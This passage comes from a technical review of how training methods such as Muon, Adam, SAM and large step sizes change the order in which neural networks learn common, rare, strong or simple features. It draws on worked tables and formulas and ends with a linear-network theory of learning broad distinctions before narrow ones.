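Under spectral gradient descent, every weight grows at rate 1 until it reaches its final value. Vasudeva and colleagues simulate three classes with shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $\mu=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.125$. With those values the formulas give:

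| Share of the data | Final weight | Gradient descent reaches 95% of it at time | Spectral gradient descent reaches 95% of it at time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 4.8 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 7.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 9.2 | 0.58 |

The times in the last two columns depend on how we scale the step size, so only the order within each column matters. Gradient descent finishes learning the most common class first. Spectral gradient descent finishes learning the rarest class first, because all the weights grow together and the rarest class's weight has the least distance to cover.

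Vasudeva and colleagues prove that until spectral gradient descent has fitted the rarest class, its loss on that class is at least $\mu t/4$ lower than gradient descent's. A similar bound holds against normalized gradient descent, which in their simulation moves the weights along the same path as gradient descent, only faster. The theorem applies only when the rarest class makes up at most about 1.7% of the data, for three classes with this noise, but the simulation shows the gap at 20%. Spectral gradient descent and gradient descent end at the same weights, so the advantage exists only if training stops early.

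A rare class differs slightly from a rare feature, because each class here has its own label, as when we label cats by breed, and the classes share no features. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) studies a similar setting with cross-entropy loss, in which a linear model stores facts that appear with different frequencies. Under gradient descent, the loss on a fact of frequency $p_j$ falls like $1/(p_jt)$, so a fact ten times rarer has ten times the loss at any late time. Under Muon without momentum, the loss on each of the $K$ facts falls roughly like $Ke^{-t}$.

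The next experiment tested a two-layer ReLU network on handwritten digits. The training set kept different fractions of the images for different groups, but the test set was balanced. Plain stochastic gradient descent was slow because it learned the rare groups slowly, and Muon without momentum overcame much of this imbalance. Full Muon matched AdamW, a common version of Adam, on the frequent group and was more accurate on the rare one. However, every optimizer used the same step size, 0.005, which may suit some better than others.

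Results are similar in larger networks. Vasudeva and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after making some classes 20 times larger than others. All three optimizers they tried had about the same accuracy on the large classes, but Muon was more accurate on the small ones, especially early in training.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, compared Muon and Adam on a language model with 160 million parameters. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. Most of the gain came from the parts of the network that earlier research identifies as storing facts. Using Muon only in those parts gave a loss of 3.59, while using it only on the matrices that decide where the network attends gave 3.89. These losses average over all the text, so they don't show which facts improved. In their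 separate test with facts of very unequal frequency, both optimizers learned the frequent facts well, but Muon learned the rare ones better.

### Two features in the same example

In the cat example, one photograph contains both a common feature and a rare one. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a task with the same structure. Each example names a subject and a relation, such as France and capital, and the network has to answer Paris. There are 64 subjects and 16 relations, so each subject appears in one example in 64 and each relation in one in 16.

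Gradient descent with very small steps provably learns the relations first. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, learning the subjects takes about $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long, up to logarithmic factors. In a simulation with 64 subjects and 16 relations, this ratio was about 2, and the spectral method reduced it to nearly 1. The theorem concerns a simplified one-layer attention network, not a ReLU network. It is still more relevant to the cat example than the results on rare classes are, because the two features appear in the same examples.

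Vasudeva and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a network learned to identify organisms from attributes, some shared by all animals and others by narrower groups. Gradient descent learned the split between plants and animals first, while Muon learned broad and narrow categories at more similar rates.

### Why Adam gives mixed results

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size, so all weights move by similar amounts. Theorists often replace it with sign gradient descent, which keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient. If every feature has its own input number, as in the small input in the second section, the sign update strengthens the weights for ears and fur equally.

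The result is very different for the second matrix above. All four of its entries are positive, so the sign update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=2\,aa^\top.$$

This update contains only the common link, so it favors that link more than gradient descent does. If the common part of the gradient later falls below 0.05, the off-diagonal entries turn negative and the update becomes $2\,bb^\top$, which contains only the rare link. So the same optimizer learns two features together in one coordinate system and strictly one after the other in another.

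Li, Wang and colleagues prove that sign gradient descent performs as well as Muon if it uses coordinates in which each fact has its own entry, but these are usually unknown. In other coordinates, frequent facts dominate the signs and mask the rare ones. Li, Di and colleagues find that the choice of coordinates can reverse the order. With some vector representations of the words, sign gradient descent learns subjects and relations together. With another, it learns subjects first, by a factor of $\sqrt S$ up to logarithms, although each subject is rarer than each relation.

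This dependence may explain why experiments give conflicting results for Adam. Wang and colleagues find that Adam does worse than Muon on rare facts. Vasudeva and colleagues find that Adam catches up with Muon by the end of training on an image task with a misleading feature. When they fine-tune a language model to judge how two sentences relate, Adam does better than Muon on the hardest groups of examples.

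Adam can also differ from gradient descent when no feature is rare. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proves that, for two-layer ReLU networks trained on data made of Gaussian clusters, gradient descent learns a linear rule, while Adam learns a nonlinear rule closer to the best possible one.

### What equal growth costs

A network can benefit from learning common features first. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a linear network with seven input sources and seven output sources that share one hidden layer. The task was always to map the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed vectors, but each input source encoded the numbers differently. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of input and output sources.

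The networks trained with stochastic gradient descent and spectral gradient descent both fitted the training data perfectly. The one trained with stochastic gradient descent was also correct on unseen combinations, because it had learned the single mapping behind all of them. The one trained with spectral gradient descent had memorized each training combination separately.

In a second experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, whose position revealed the label, and tested how well a convolutional network classified digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent did better, since it relied on the digit's shape for longer. When the pixel was bright, the network trained with Muon did better, because gradient descent concentrated on the pixel while Muon learned both the pixel and the shape.

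Vasudeva and colleagues used colored digits whose color matched the label 99% of the time, and found that Muon did better on the exceptions. Color was the stronger signal in this data. Both papers' results therefore fit the same pattern, in which equal growth helps when the useful feature is the weaker one and hurts when it is the stronger one.

### Small batches bring back some of the order

The theorems on spectral gradient descent use the exact gradient, while in practice each step uses a small batch of examples. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that the resulting noise can restore the order in linear networks. For a singular value $g$, the paper models the update as $\operatorname{sign}(g + \xi)$, where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average update is $\operatorname{erf}\big(g/(\sqrt2\,\sigma)\big)$, where erf is the error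 function, which is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones.

With the two singular values from the first matrix, the average steps are:

| Noise | Step for the common feature ($g=0.5$) | Step for the rare feature ($g=0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma=0.01$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $\sigma=1$ | 0.38 | 0.04 |

When the noise is large, the sign is nearly random and only its average depends on $g$, so the common feature again moves about ten times as fast. Jacobs and Burkholz assume noise of equal size in every direction and say that this assumption may be why their formula separates the features less sharply than their simulations with real batches.

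Their evidence from larger networks is indirect because they measured effective rank, which indicates how many directions a weight matrix uses, rather than which features a network learned first. In an image transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch at a fixed step size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%. The effect is unlikely to cancel Muon's advantage completely, since language models trained on batches still learn rare words and facts faster with Muon.

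### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first moves the weights a fixed distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. It aims to find weights whose whole neighborhood has a low loss.

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, show that this can reverse the order in a two-layer diagonal linear network. Such a network multiplies each input number by the product of two weights, $\beta_j=w_j^{(1)}w_j^{(2)}$, and adds up the results. They train it on a single positive example, $\mu=(1,2)$, whose second number is the major feature and first number the minor one. If all the weights start at the same positive value, each coefficient grows at the rate

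$$r_j=2\mu_j\Big(1-\frac{\rho\,\mu_j}{n}\Big),\qquad n=\sqrt{2(\mu_1^2\beta_1+\mu_2^2\beta_2)}.$$

Here $n$ is the length of the gradient without its residual. Setting $\rho=0$ gives gradient descent, where the major feature grows at rate 4 and the minor one at rate 2.

The bracket comes from the normalization. SAM's shift has length $\rho$ no matter how small the weights are, so it matters most early in training. The shift is proportional to the gradient, so it changes the major feature's weights the most. It raises the loss by lowering those weights, so at the shifted point the major feature's gradient is small or even has the wrong sign. As the weights grow, the fixed-length shift matters less and SAM behaves more like gradient descent.

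Take $\rho=1$ and let every weight start at 0.6. Then $n$ is 1.9, the minor feature grows at rate 0.95, and the major feature *shrinks* at rate 0.22. Solving the equations numerically gives:

| Time | Minor coefficient | Major coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 18 | 14 |
| 4 | 120 | 560 |

The major feature starts to grow faster once $n$ exceeds 3, at about time 1.7, and overtakes the minor one at about time 3.2. However, this time scale leaves out the residual. By time 3.2 the network's score on the example is above 70, so the residual is almost zero, and ordinary training would need more than $10^{20}$ units of time to reach that point. From this starting point, the network would rely mainly on the minor feature throughout any practical run.

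The result depends heavily on the starting size of the weights. In this example, the major feature grows faster from the start if the weights start above about 0.95. If they start too small, both coefficients shrink to zero and the network learns nothing. Moon and colleagues also prove that if the loss goes to zero and the coefficients settle into a fixed direction, that direction is the same as for gradient descent. A one-layer linear model doesn't show the reversal.

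The theorem compares features of different strength in one example, so it doesn't cover features of different frequency. In a test on handwritten digits, Moon and colleagues found that SAM put relatively more weight on faint background pixels than gradient descent did, which isn't necessarily useful. Other evidence suggests that SAM evens out learning on photographs. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) compares SAM with stochastic gradient descent on four image datasets that each combine an easy feature with a hard one, and attributes SAM's better features to more balanced learning.

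### Large steps that overshoot

With a large step size, the network's output can jump back and forth across its target. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can help a two-layer network learn a weak feature. In the paper's data, every example contains the weak feature, and most also contain a strong one whose vector is at least ten times as long. A feature's growth rate depends on the square of its vector's length, so the strong feature grows far faster even though it is less common.

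The network has a squared ReLU activation and trains on squared loss with targets of $+1$ and $-1$. With small steps, the output on examples containing the strong feature moves smoothly to the target, so their residuals vanish. If the strong feature's alignment grows 100-fold during this time, the alignment of a feature a tenth as strong grows by only about 5%.

A simplified version with one neuron shows what large steps do. Let the output on a strong example be $u^2$, where $u$ is the response to the strong feature, and let each step change $u$ by $h(1-u^2)u$. With $h=1.115$, $u$ settles into a cycle between 0.80 and 1.12:

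| Response $u$ | Output | Residual | Change in $u$, divided by $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | +0.36 | +0.29 |
| 1.12 | 1.26 | −0.26 | −0.29 |

The changes in $u$ cancel over one cycle, but the residuals don't, because a smaller residual produces the same change when $u$ is larger. The residuals sum to +0.10 per cycle, and the weak feature grows slightly each cycle in proportion to this sum. If it is a tenth as strong, its alignment grows 100-fold in about 8,000 steps.

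Lu and colleagues prove that with large steps the network eventually learns the weak feature well enough to classify examples that lack the strong one, while with small steps its alignment with the weak feature stays near its starting value. They assume that the output on strong examples keeps missing its target by at least a fixed amount, rather than deriving this from the step size. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) restates the result with that condition.

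They tested it with 16 training examples, two of which lacked the strong feature. Test accuracy averaged 99.38% with a step size of 1.2 and 93.75% with 0.1. One test example in eight lacked the strong feature, so a network that guessed on those and got the rest right would also average 93.75%. The larger step size was above the range the theorem allows, so the effect extends beyond that range.

The argument depends on squared loss, whose residual changes sign when the output overshoots the target. With cross-entropy, the residual on an example's own class is always positive, so the cancellation in the table can't happen in the same way.

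### Large steps at the start of training

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, prove that the common practice of starting with a large step size and lowering it later can change which pattern a two-layer ReLU network learns first. Their data contains two patterns. The first needs only a linear rule, but it is noisy and takes many examples to learn. The second has almost no noise but needs a nonlinear rule. In their illustration, 20% of examples contain only the first pattern, 20% only the second, and 60% both.

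With a small step size, the network quickly memorizes the second pattern. The examples that contain both patterns then have small residuals, so the network learns the first pattern only from the 20% of examples that lack the second. With a large step size, the updates are too noisy for the network to fit the second pattern, which is nonlinear. The network instead learns the first pattern from 80% of the examples, then learns the second after the step size drops. This delay does little harm because the second pattern is easy to learn from few examples.

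Both patterns appear in 80% of the examples, so frequency doesn't decide the order here. As in the coarse-label theorem, once the network learns one pattern, the residual is small on examples that contain both, so it learns little more from them. Li, Wei and Ma model small-batch noise as Gaussian noise added to each gradient, whereas Lu and colleagues analyze the steps themselves without adding noise.

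They also added a small, easily memorized patch to CIFAR-10 images. A network with a small initial step size learned the patch immediately and did worse on unmodified images. With a large initial step size, the network did not learn the patch until the step size dropped.

Later work shows that large steps benefit some examples at the expense of others. Networks trained with large steps often reach the edge of stability, where the loss's greatest curvature in any direction is about two divided by the step size, and any more curvature would make the steps diverge. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* tests the effect of training at this edge by copying a network when it gets there and halving the step size for one copy. The network was trained with squared loss to classify 10,000 photographs of cars and trucks.

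The copy with the larger steps learned typical photographs more slowly but learned two small groups faster: 50 mislabeled photographs and 50 that the experimenters had shifted far from the rest in a shared direction. The advantage largely disappeared when each shifted photograph moved in its own random direction instead. A shared direction in 0.5% of the images is much like a rare feature, so this result supports the idea that large steps help with such features. Under cross-entropy, though, only the mislabeled photographs benefited.

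### Does the difference last?

An optimizer that changes the order doesn't always change the final network. If the loss has a single minimum, every method that converges reaches it, so the order matters only during training. If it has many minima, the order can affect which one the network reaches.

| Method | Changes the ratio between features? | Final result compared with small gradient steps |
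|---|---|---|
| Normalized gradient descent | No | Same in the linear model with squared loss |
| Spectral gradient descent | Yes, toward equal growth | Same in that model; different with cross-entropy |
| Sign gradient descent | Depends on the coordinates | Different with cross-entropy |
| SAM, two-layer diagonal network | Yes, toward the minor feature | Same direction, if the loss reaches zero |
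| Large steps | Yes | The network learns a weak feature that small steps miss |

The entries for cross-entropy come from an experiment by Vasudeva and colleagues with 20 classes of unequal size and 100 examples in 200 dimensions. Many linear models fit such data perfectly. Each optimizer moved toward a different one because, although all of them maximized the margin (the smallest lead of the right answer over the wrong ones), they measured the size of the weights differently. Spectral gradient descent was most accurate on the rare classes when training stopped early, and normalized and sign gradient descent did not match that accuracy at any stopping point.

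## What if the rarer feature is stronger or simpler?

A rare feature can grow faster than a common one if it is strong enough, because the growth law multiplies frequency by the square of strength. A network also often learns a label faster from a simple feature, such as a single input entry, than from a combination of several entries, even if the simple feature is less reliable. Frequency therefore decides the order only among features of similar strength and complexity.

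### How strong a rare feature must be

Suppose a class has one feature that appears in every example at strength 1, and another that appears in a tenth of the examples at strength 4. Frequency times strength squared is 1 for the common feature and $0.1\times4^2=1.6$ for the rare one, so the rare feature grows faster.

This holds if the second layer is fixed, but not if training adjusts both layers of a ReLU network. Let $a$ be a neuron's response to a feature of strength $s$ and frequency $\rho$, and let $b$ be its output weight. While the residual is one half,

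$$\frac{da}{dt}=\tfrac12\rho s^2\,b,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=\tfrac12\rho\,a,$$

so both grow exponentially at rate $\tfrac12\rho s$. Strength now counts only once, and the comparison becomes 0.4 for the rare feature against 1 for the common one.

The table shows when the network's response to each feature reaches 1 if the residual stays at one half and each neuron's weights start at 0.01 along its feature's direction.

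| Network | Rare feature, strength 4 | Common feature, strength 1 | Strength at which the rare feature would tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, second layer fixed | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| $z^2$, second layer fixed | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| $\max(0,z)^3$, second layer fixed | 10 | 66 | 2.1 |
| ReLU, both layers trained | 20 | 9.2 | 7.8 |

The rarer feature needs the least extra strength with the cubic activation, because a longer feature vector also has a larger inner product with the starting weights, and this activation amplifies any initial advantage.

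Strength has a much larger effect when the two features share their examples, as ears and fur do under coarse labels. If fur has strength 2 instead of 1 in the simplified version with 20 breeds and a fixed second layer, the response to fur grows $4/20$ as fast as the response to ears, as it would with five breeds and equal strengths. It reaches 1 at time 340, compared with 1.3 billion when fur has strength 1. The theorem for coarse labels therefore depends heavily on its assumption that all features are equally strong.

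Learning the rarer feature first does little to slow the common one. If a network first learns a strong feature found in a tenth of the examples, the residual shrinks on that tenth only. The other examples still contain the common feature and still have large residuals, so learning of the common feature slows by at most about a tenth. By contrast, when the network learns ears first, the residual shrinks on every photograph that shows fur.

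In experiments, a feature's strength can outweigh its reliability. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated inputs from two features and scaled each one separately. One feature matched the label in 90% of examples, while the other matched it in 85% but was 64 times as large. ReLU networks relied on the larger feature more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias grew with depth. Linear networks showed little of it, probably because a linear model has a single best solution on this data, and strength affects only how soon training reaches it.

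They also trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors both predicted the label. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, the network relied more on the circle's color, even when that color was the less reliable predictor. This could help explain why networks often classify photographs by their background, which usually covers more of the image than the object does.

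### Features that differ only in weight

In the regression problem of Ren and colleagues, directions differ only in weight. If the weight of the $p$-th direction is proportional to $p^{-0.8}$, the network takes about 40 times as long to learn the hundredth direction as the first.

In this regression problem, learning one direction doesn't slow the learning of others. Each direction explains a part of the target that no other direction can, so fitting it removes only that part of the error. The network therefore learns light directions late, but it doesn't skip them unless it is too small. It needs about $P\log P$ neurons to learn the $P$ heaviest directions. In classification, by contrast, ears alone can account for the label "cat", which leaves little error to learn fur from.

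The amount of data can also limit which features a network learns. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, ask how many examples the best possible learner would need, whatever its training method. One network produces noisy answers to random inputs, and the learner tries to recover that network's features. A feature with output weight $v$ becomes recoverable when

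$$\frac{n}{d}\cdot\frac{v^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon}$$

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation, where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ the dimension, $\Delta$ the variance of the noise and $\varepsilon$ the learner's remaining error. At a given level of noise and error, a feature with half the weight needs four times as many examples. As the data grows, the features become recoverable one after another, each in a sudden jump.

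This result concerns sample size, not training time, and its derivation is heuristic, though it agrees with simulations. A network may miss a weak feature because there is too little data to reveal it, in which case more training steps won't help. Nguyen and Barbier also trained networks with Adam on such data, and those much wider than the number of recoverable features did worse on new inputs. The online training of Ren and colleagues shows the same dependence on weight, since the number of examples it needs grows with the inverse square of the smallest weight to be learned.

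### Why a simple feature starts ahead

Simplicity affects the order in which features are learned because a simple feature produces a larger gradient at the start of training. For example, in the XOR data of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the label is $+1$ if the first two entries differ and $-1$ if they match, and the third entry is a shortcut that is wrong in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

At the start, all residuals have the same size. For a neuron that supports the label $+1$, each step changes the weight on an entry in proportion to the average of the label times that entry, taken over the examples that activate the neuron. Over all examples, this average is zero for both entries of the XOR rule:

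| First entry | Second entry | Label | Label × first entry | Label × second entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| | | Average | 0 | 0 |

For the shortcut, the average is $1-2\lambda$, or 0.8 if the shortcut is wrong in 10% of examples.

The XOR rule produces a small gradient because a ReLU neuron is active on only about half the examples. With 100 entries, a typical random neuron with a positive weight on the second entry is active on about 54% of the examples in which that entry is $+1$ and 46% of those in which it is $-1$. This imbalance contributes about $-0.04$ to the first weight, while the shortcut's weight receives about $0.8\times\tfrac12=0.4$. The shortcut's contribution is therefore about ten times larger in magnitude, and this ratio generally grows like $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is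 the number of entries.

Each of the two XOR weights changes at a rate proportional to the other weight, so if a neuron is slightly aligned with the rule at first, its alignment grows exponentially.

More complex rules start with even smaller gradients. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) compares labels that equal the product of several entries, where each additional entry shrinks the initial gradient by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. For $d=100$, a product of two entries has an initial gradient about 100 times as large as a product of four. Ignoring constants, even if the product of four always gives the right label, the product of two has the larger initial gradient as long as it is right in more than about 50.5% of examples.

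### The shortcut and the XOR rule together

In the theorem of LaBonte and Muthukumar, the shortcut is almost always right. Each neuron starts with a weight vector of length $\theta$ and an output weight of $+\theta$ or $-\theta$, and each step has size $\eta$. Training has three phases:

1. For about $\sqrt{\log d/d}\,/\eta$ steps, the sign of each neuron's shortcut weight comes to match the sign of its output weight.
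2. For about $\log\log d/\eta$ steps, the shortcut weights grow exponentially, until the network's answer follows the shortcut on almost every input. Alignment with the XOR rule also grows, but it started about $\sqrt d$ behind.
3. For the rest of training, the shortcut grows more slowly because the network already fits most examples, and alignment with the XOR rule hardly grows at all.

Training takes about $\log d/\eta$ steps. By the end, the network's error on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label is at most $d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$, and so is its accuracy on examples where the shortcut disagrees.

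Their simulation showed the same phases. It used 100 entries, 10 neurons, batches of 5,000 examples, a step size of 0.05 and $\theta=0.01$. Its shortcut was wrong in 10% of examples, a fixed rate that the theorem doesn't cover.

The shortcut suppresses learning of the XOR rule partly through the residual, as ears suppress learning of fur, and partly through the activation. The network can learn the XOR rule only from examples in which the first two entries determine whether a neuron responds, but when a neuron has a large shortcut weight, the shortcut almost alone determines whether it responds.

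Suppose a neuron's alignment with the XOR rule is 0.1, and the other entries add random noise of standard deviation 1 to its inner product. The first two entries can then switch the neuron on or off in about 11% of examples if the shortcut weight is zero, but in only about 0.13% if it is 3.

The signal-noise models leave out this second kind of suppression. Their networks apply the activation to each patch separately, so a neuron's response to an ear patch can't change its response to a fur patch. Features in these models affect each other only through the residual.

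Features that share one activation can also help each other grow. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that a two-layer ReLU network learns background features uncorrelated with the label, even when they are perpendicular to the useful features.

Suppose grass appears in 40% of cow photographs and 40% of other photographs. In the patch models, a cow neuron responds to the grass in both groups, so it adds and subtracts grass in equal amounts at the start of training. If each input is instead the sum of its features, a neuron that has begun to detect cows responds mostly to cow photographs, so it adds the grass from those and subtracts very little from the rest. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network works well on data like its training data but fails when the background changes. A linear network doesn't learn the background, because its neurons respond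 to both classes.

### A shortcut that is sometimes wrong

If the shortcut's error rate stays fixed, the shortcut eventually stops growing, when the network's confidence in it matches its reliability, and the network has another chance to learn the XOR rule. With an error rate of 10%, the network then gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. The residual is 0.1 on the 90% of examples where the shortcut is right and 0.9 on the other 10%, so it averages 0.18, compared with 0.5 if the network had learned nothing.

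The gradient for the more complex feature shrinks by the same ratio, to 36% of what it would be without the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues derive the general factor, $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$. LaBonte and Muthukumar also use an idealized single-neuron model to estimate when the XOR rule overtakes the shortcut. The last column of the table applies their formula, assuming the XOR alignment is 0.001 when the shortcut stops growing.

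| Shortcut's error rate | Gradient for the complex feature, relative to no shortcut | Time until the XOR rule overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 16 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 570 |

The single neuron may not represent the whole network well. The formula relies on the XOR rule growing in a neuron that already has a large output weight from the shortcut, but in the simulations different neurons learned the shortcut and the XOR rule. The simulations do support the main prediction. With a high enough error rate, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, several neurons learned the XOR rule around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups of examples correctly.

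Qiu and colleagues found much the same with more complex features. They trained a two-layer network of 100 neurons on unlimited fresh data and measured how long it took to learn a fully reliable core feature. Learning took longer when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable, and even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed it. The network still learned the core feature eventually, including when the shortcut agreed with it in 99% of examples. When training data was limited, slower learning also meant worse final performance.

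The stages overlapped when the labels came from a "staircase" of terms, $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots$, in which learning one term helps with the next. On this data, the network learned parts of the shortcut and the core feature at the same time. A common remedy for shortcuts is to stop training early and give extra weight to the examples the network still misclassifies. This remedy, which assumes that the network has learned only the shortcut by then, failed on the staircase data.

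### Earlier work on simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary a classifier needs to use it. A feature that separates the classes at a single threshold needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes across five intervals needs four. When both kinds predicted the label perfectly, networks relied only on the simpler kind, and changing the complex features had essentially no effect on their answers. Averaging several networks didn't remove the bias.

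Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) described a related effect they named "gradient starvation," in which a network trained to minimize cross-entropy loss learns only some of the useful features. Hermann and colleagues point out that this account uses a single measure of strength for both how reliably a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it. Their experiments vary the two separately.

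Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) rigorously defined simplicity bias for two-layer networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. The proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar goes further by following ordinary training of both layers from start to finish. In practice, it may also be hard to separate how easy a feature is to learn from how reliably it predicts the label. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a measure of how easily a network picks up a shortcut rises with the shortcut's correlation with the true label.

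### A rare simple feature and a common complex one

Simplicity should outweigh frequency in the following example. Suppose the label is always the product of four entries, and a fifth entry equals the label in 10% of examples and is zero in the rest. The fifth entry is rarer than the product but simpler.

The table gives rough learning times for a ReLU network with both layers trained on inputs with 10,000 entries. Each neuron's weight vector and output weight start at size 0.01. Each time is estimated as if that row's feature were the only one. The XOR rule is included for comparison.

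| Feature | Share of examples | Response reaches 1 at time |
|---|---|---|
| One entry | 10% | about 110 |
| Product of two entries (XOR) | 100% | about 25 |
| Product of four entries | 100% | more than 12,000 |

The XOR rule is learned before the rare entry, even though it is more complex. Its initial gradient is smaller, but once a neuron has aligned with it, the neuron grows at a rate of about 0.35, compared with 0.05 for a neuron that detects the rare entry. The product of four is learned after the rare entry because the change in each weight is proportional to the product of the other three, which is tiny at the start. The table gives the time for a neuron with typical starting weights. If all four weights start 2.5 times larger, the time falls to about 2,000, which is still far later than the rare entry.

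After learning the rare entry, the network should still learn the product of four if it keeps receiving fresh examples, because 90% of them still have large residuals. On a fixed training set, it might first memorize the noise in those examples.

No one appears to have tested a stronger or simpler feature that is actually rare. Shah and colleagues came close by training networks on a simple feature that was informative in 90% of examples and nearly useless in the other 10%, alongside complex features that always identified the label. The networks relied only on the simple feature, which limited them to 95% accuracy, although networks quickly learn such complex features when trained on them alone. The large residuals on the remaining 10% should have pushed the networks toward the complex features, so the growth law doesn't fully explain this result.

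In a related test from *What shapes feature representations?*, a five-layer network trained on 256 examples relied more on a simple feature that matched the label 80% of the time than on an XOR feature that matched it 90% of the time. The simple feature was present in every example, so the test varied reliability rather than frequency.

The experiment by Lampinen and colleagues described in the first section has a suitable pair of features, the value of one digit and whether the sum of four others is odd. One could test the prediction by training a network on a single label that both features predict, with that one digit hidden in nine out of ten examples.

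## Is the same order seen outside the signal-noise model?

Yes, but in trained networks the measured order often reflects simplicity, or both simplicity and frequency. Two-layer linear networks provably learn broad distinctions before narrow ones on most hierarchical data. Image classifiers first learn patterns that a much simpler classifier could also use. Language models learn frequent words before rare ones, and changing how often a name or a task appears in the training text changes what they learn.

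### A linear network with an exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the training of a network that learns facts about living things. The input names an item, such as a canary, and the network has to list the item's properties, such as whether it moves or flies. Each item has its own input number, so only the properties show the network that a canary has more in common with a salmon than with an oak.

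The network has two layers of weights and no activation function, so its output is $W_2W_1x$. With squared loss and small steps, its learning depends on the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, which has one row per property and one column per item. The singular value decomposition (see the section on optimizers) splits this matrix into pieces called modes. Each mode gives a number to every item and to every property, and its singular value $s$ measures how much of the data it accounts for. One mode might give positive numbers to animals and to "moves", and negative numbers to plants and to "has roots".

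Let $a$ be the strength with which the network has learned a mode. It starts at a small value $\varepsilon$ and ends at $s$. If the weights start small and the inputs are uncorrelated,

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad t\approx\frac{\tau}{s}\,\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\tau$ depends on the step size and $t$ is the time until $a$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $s$. Early in training, $a$ grows exponentially at a rate proportional to $s$, much as a feature does in a ReLU network with both layers trained. The factor $s-a$ acts as a residual and stops the growth once the network has learned the mode.

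Each mode has its own residual, so the network still learns narrow distinctions, but later, as in the regression problem of Ren and colleagues.

The order depends on having two layers. With a single layer of weights, each mode's strength $b$ follows $\tau\,db/dt=s-b$, so every mode reaches half its final strength at the same time, about $0.7\tau$.

### Four living things

Saxe and colleagues illustrate the solution with four items and seven properties. One property belongs to all the items, one to each kingdom and one to each item:

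| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can find the singular values by counting shared properties. The canary has 3 properties and shares 2 of them with the salmon and 1 with each plant. For the distinction between animals and plants, we add the counts for the animals and subtract those for the plants, which gives $3+2-1-1=3$. The singular value is the square root, $\sqrt3$. The same method gives $\sqrt{3+2+1+1}=\sqrt7$ for what all four items have in common and $\sqrt{3-2}=1$ for the distinction between the canary and the salmon.

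The last column gives the time at which each mode reaches half its final strength, in units of $\tau$, if every mode starts at 0.0001:

| Mode | Singular value | Half learned at time |
|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.9 |
| Animal against plant | 1.73 | 2.8 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 4.6 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 4.6 |

Saxe and colleagues multiply the matrix by 2.8 in their simulation, which speeds up every mode but leaves the order unchanged.

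Between the second and third stages, the network gives some wrong answers that it did not give at the start. An output of 1 means that the item has the property:

| Time | Salmon moves | Canary flies | Salmon flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
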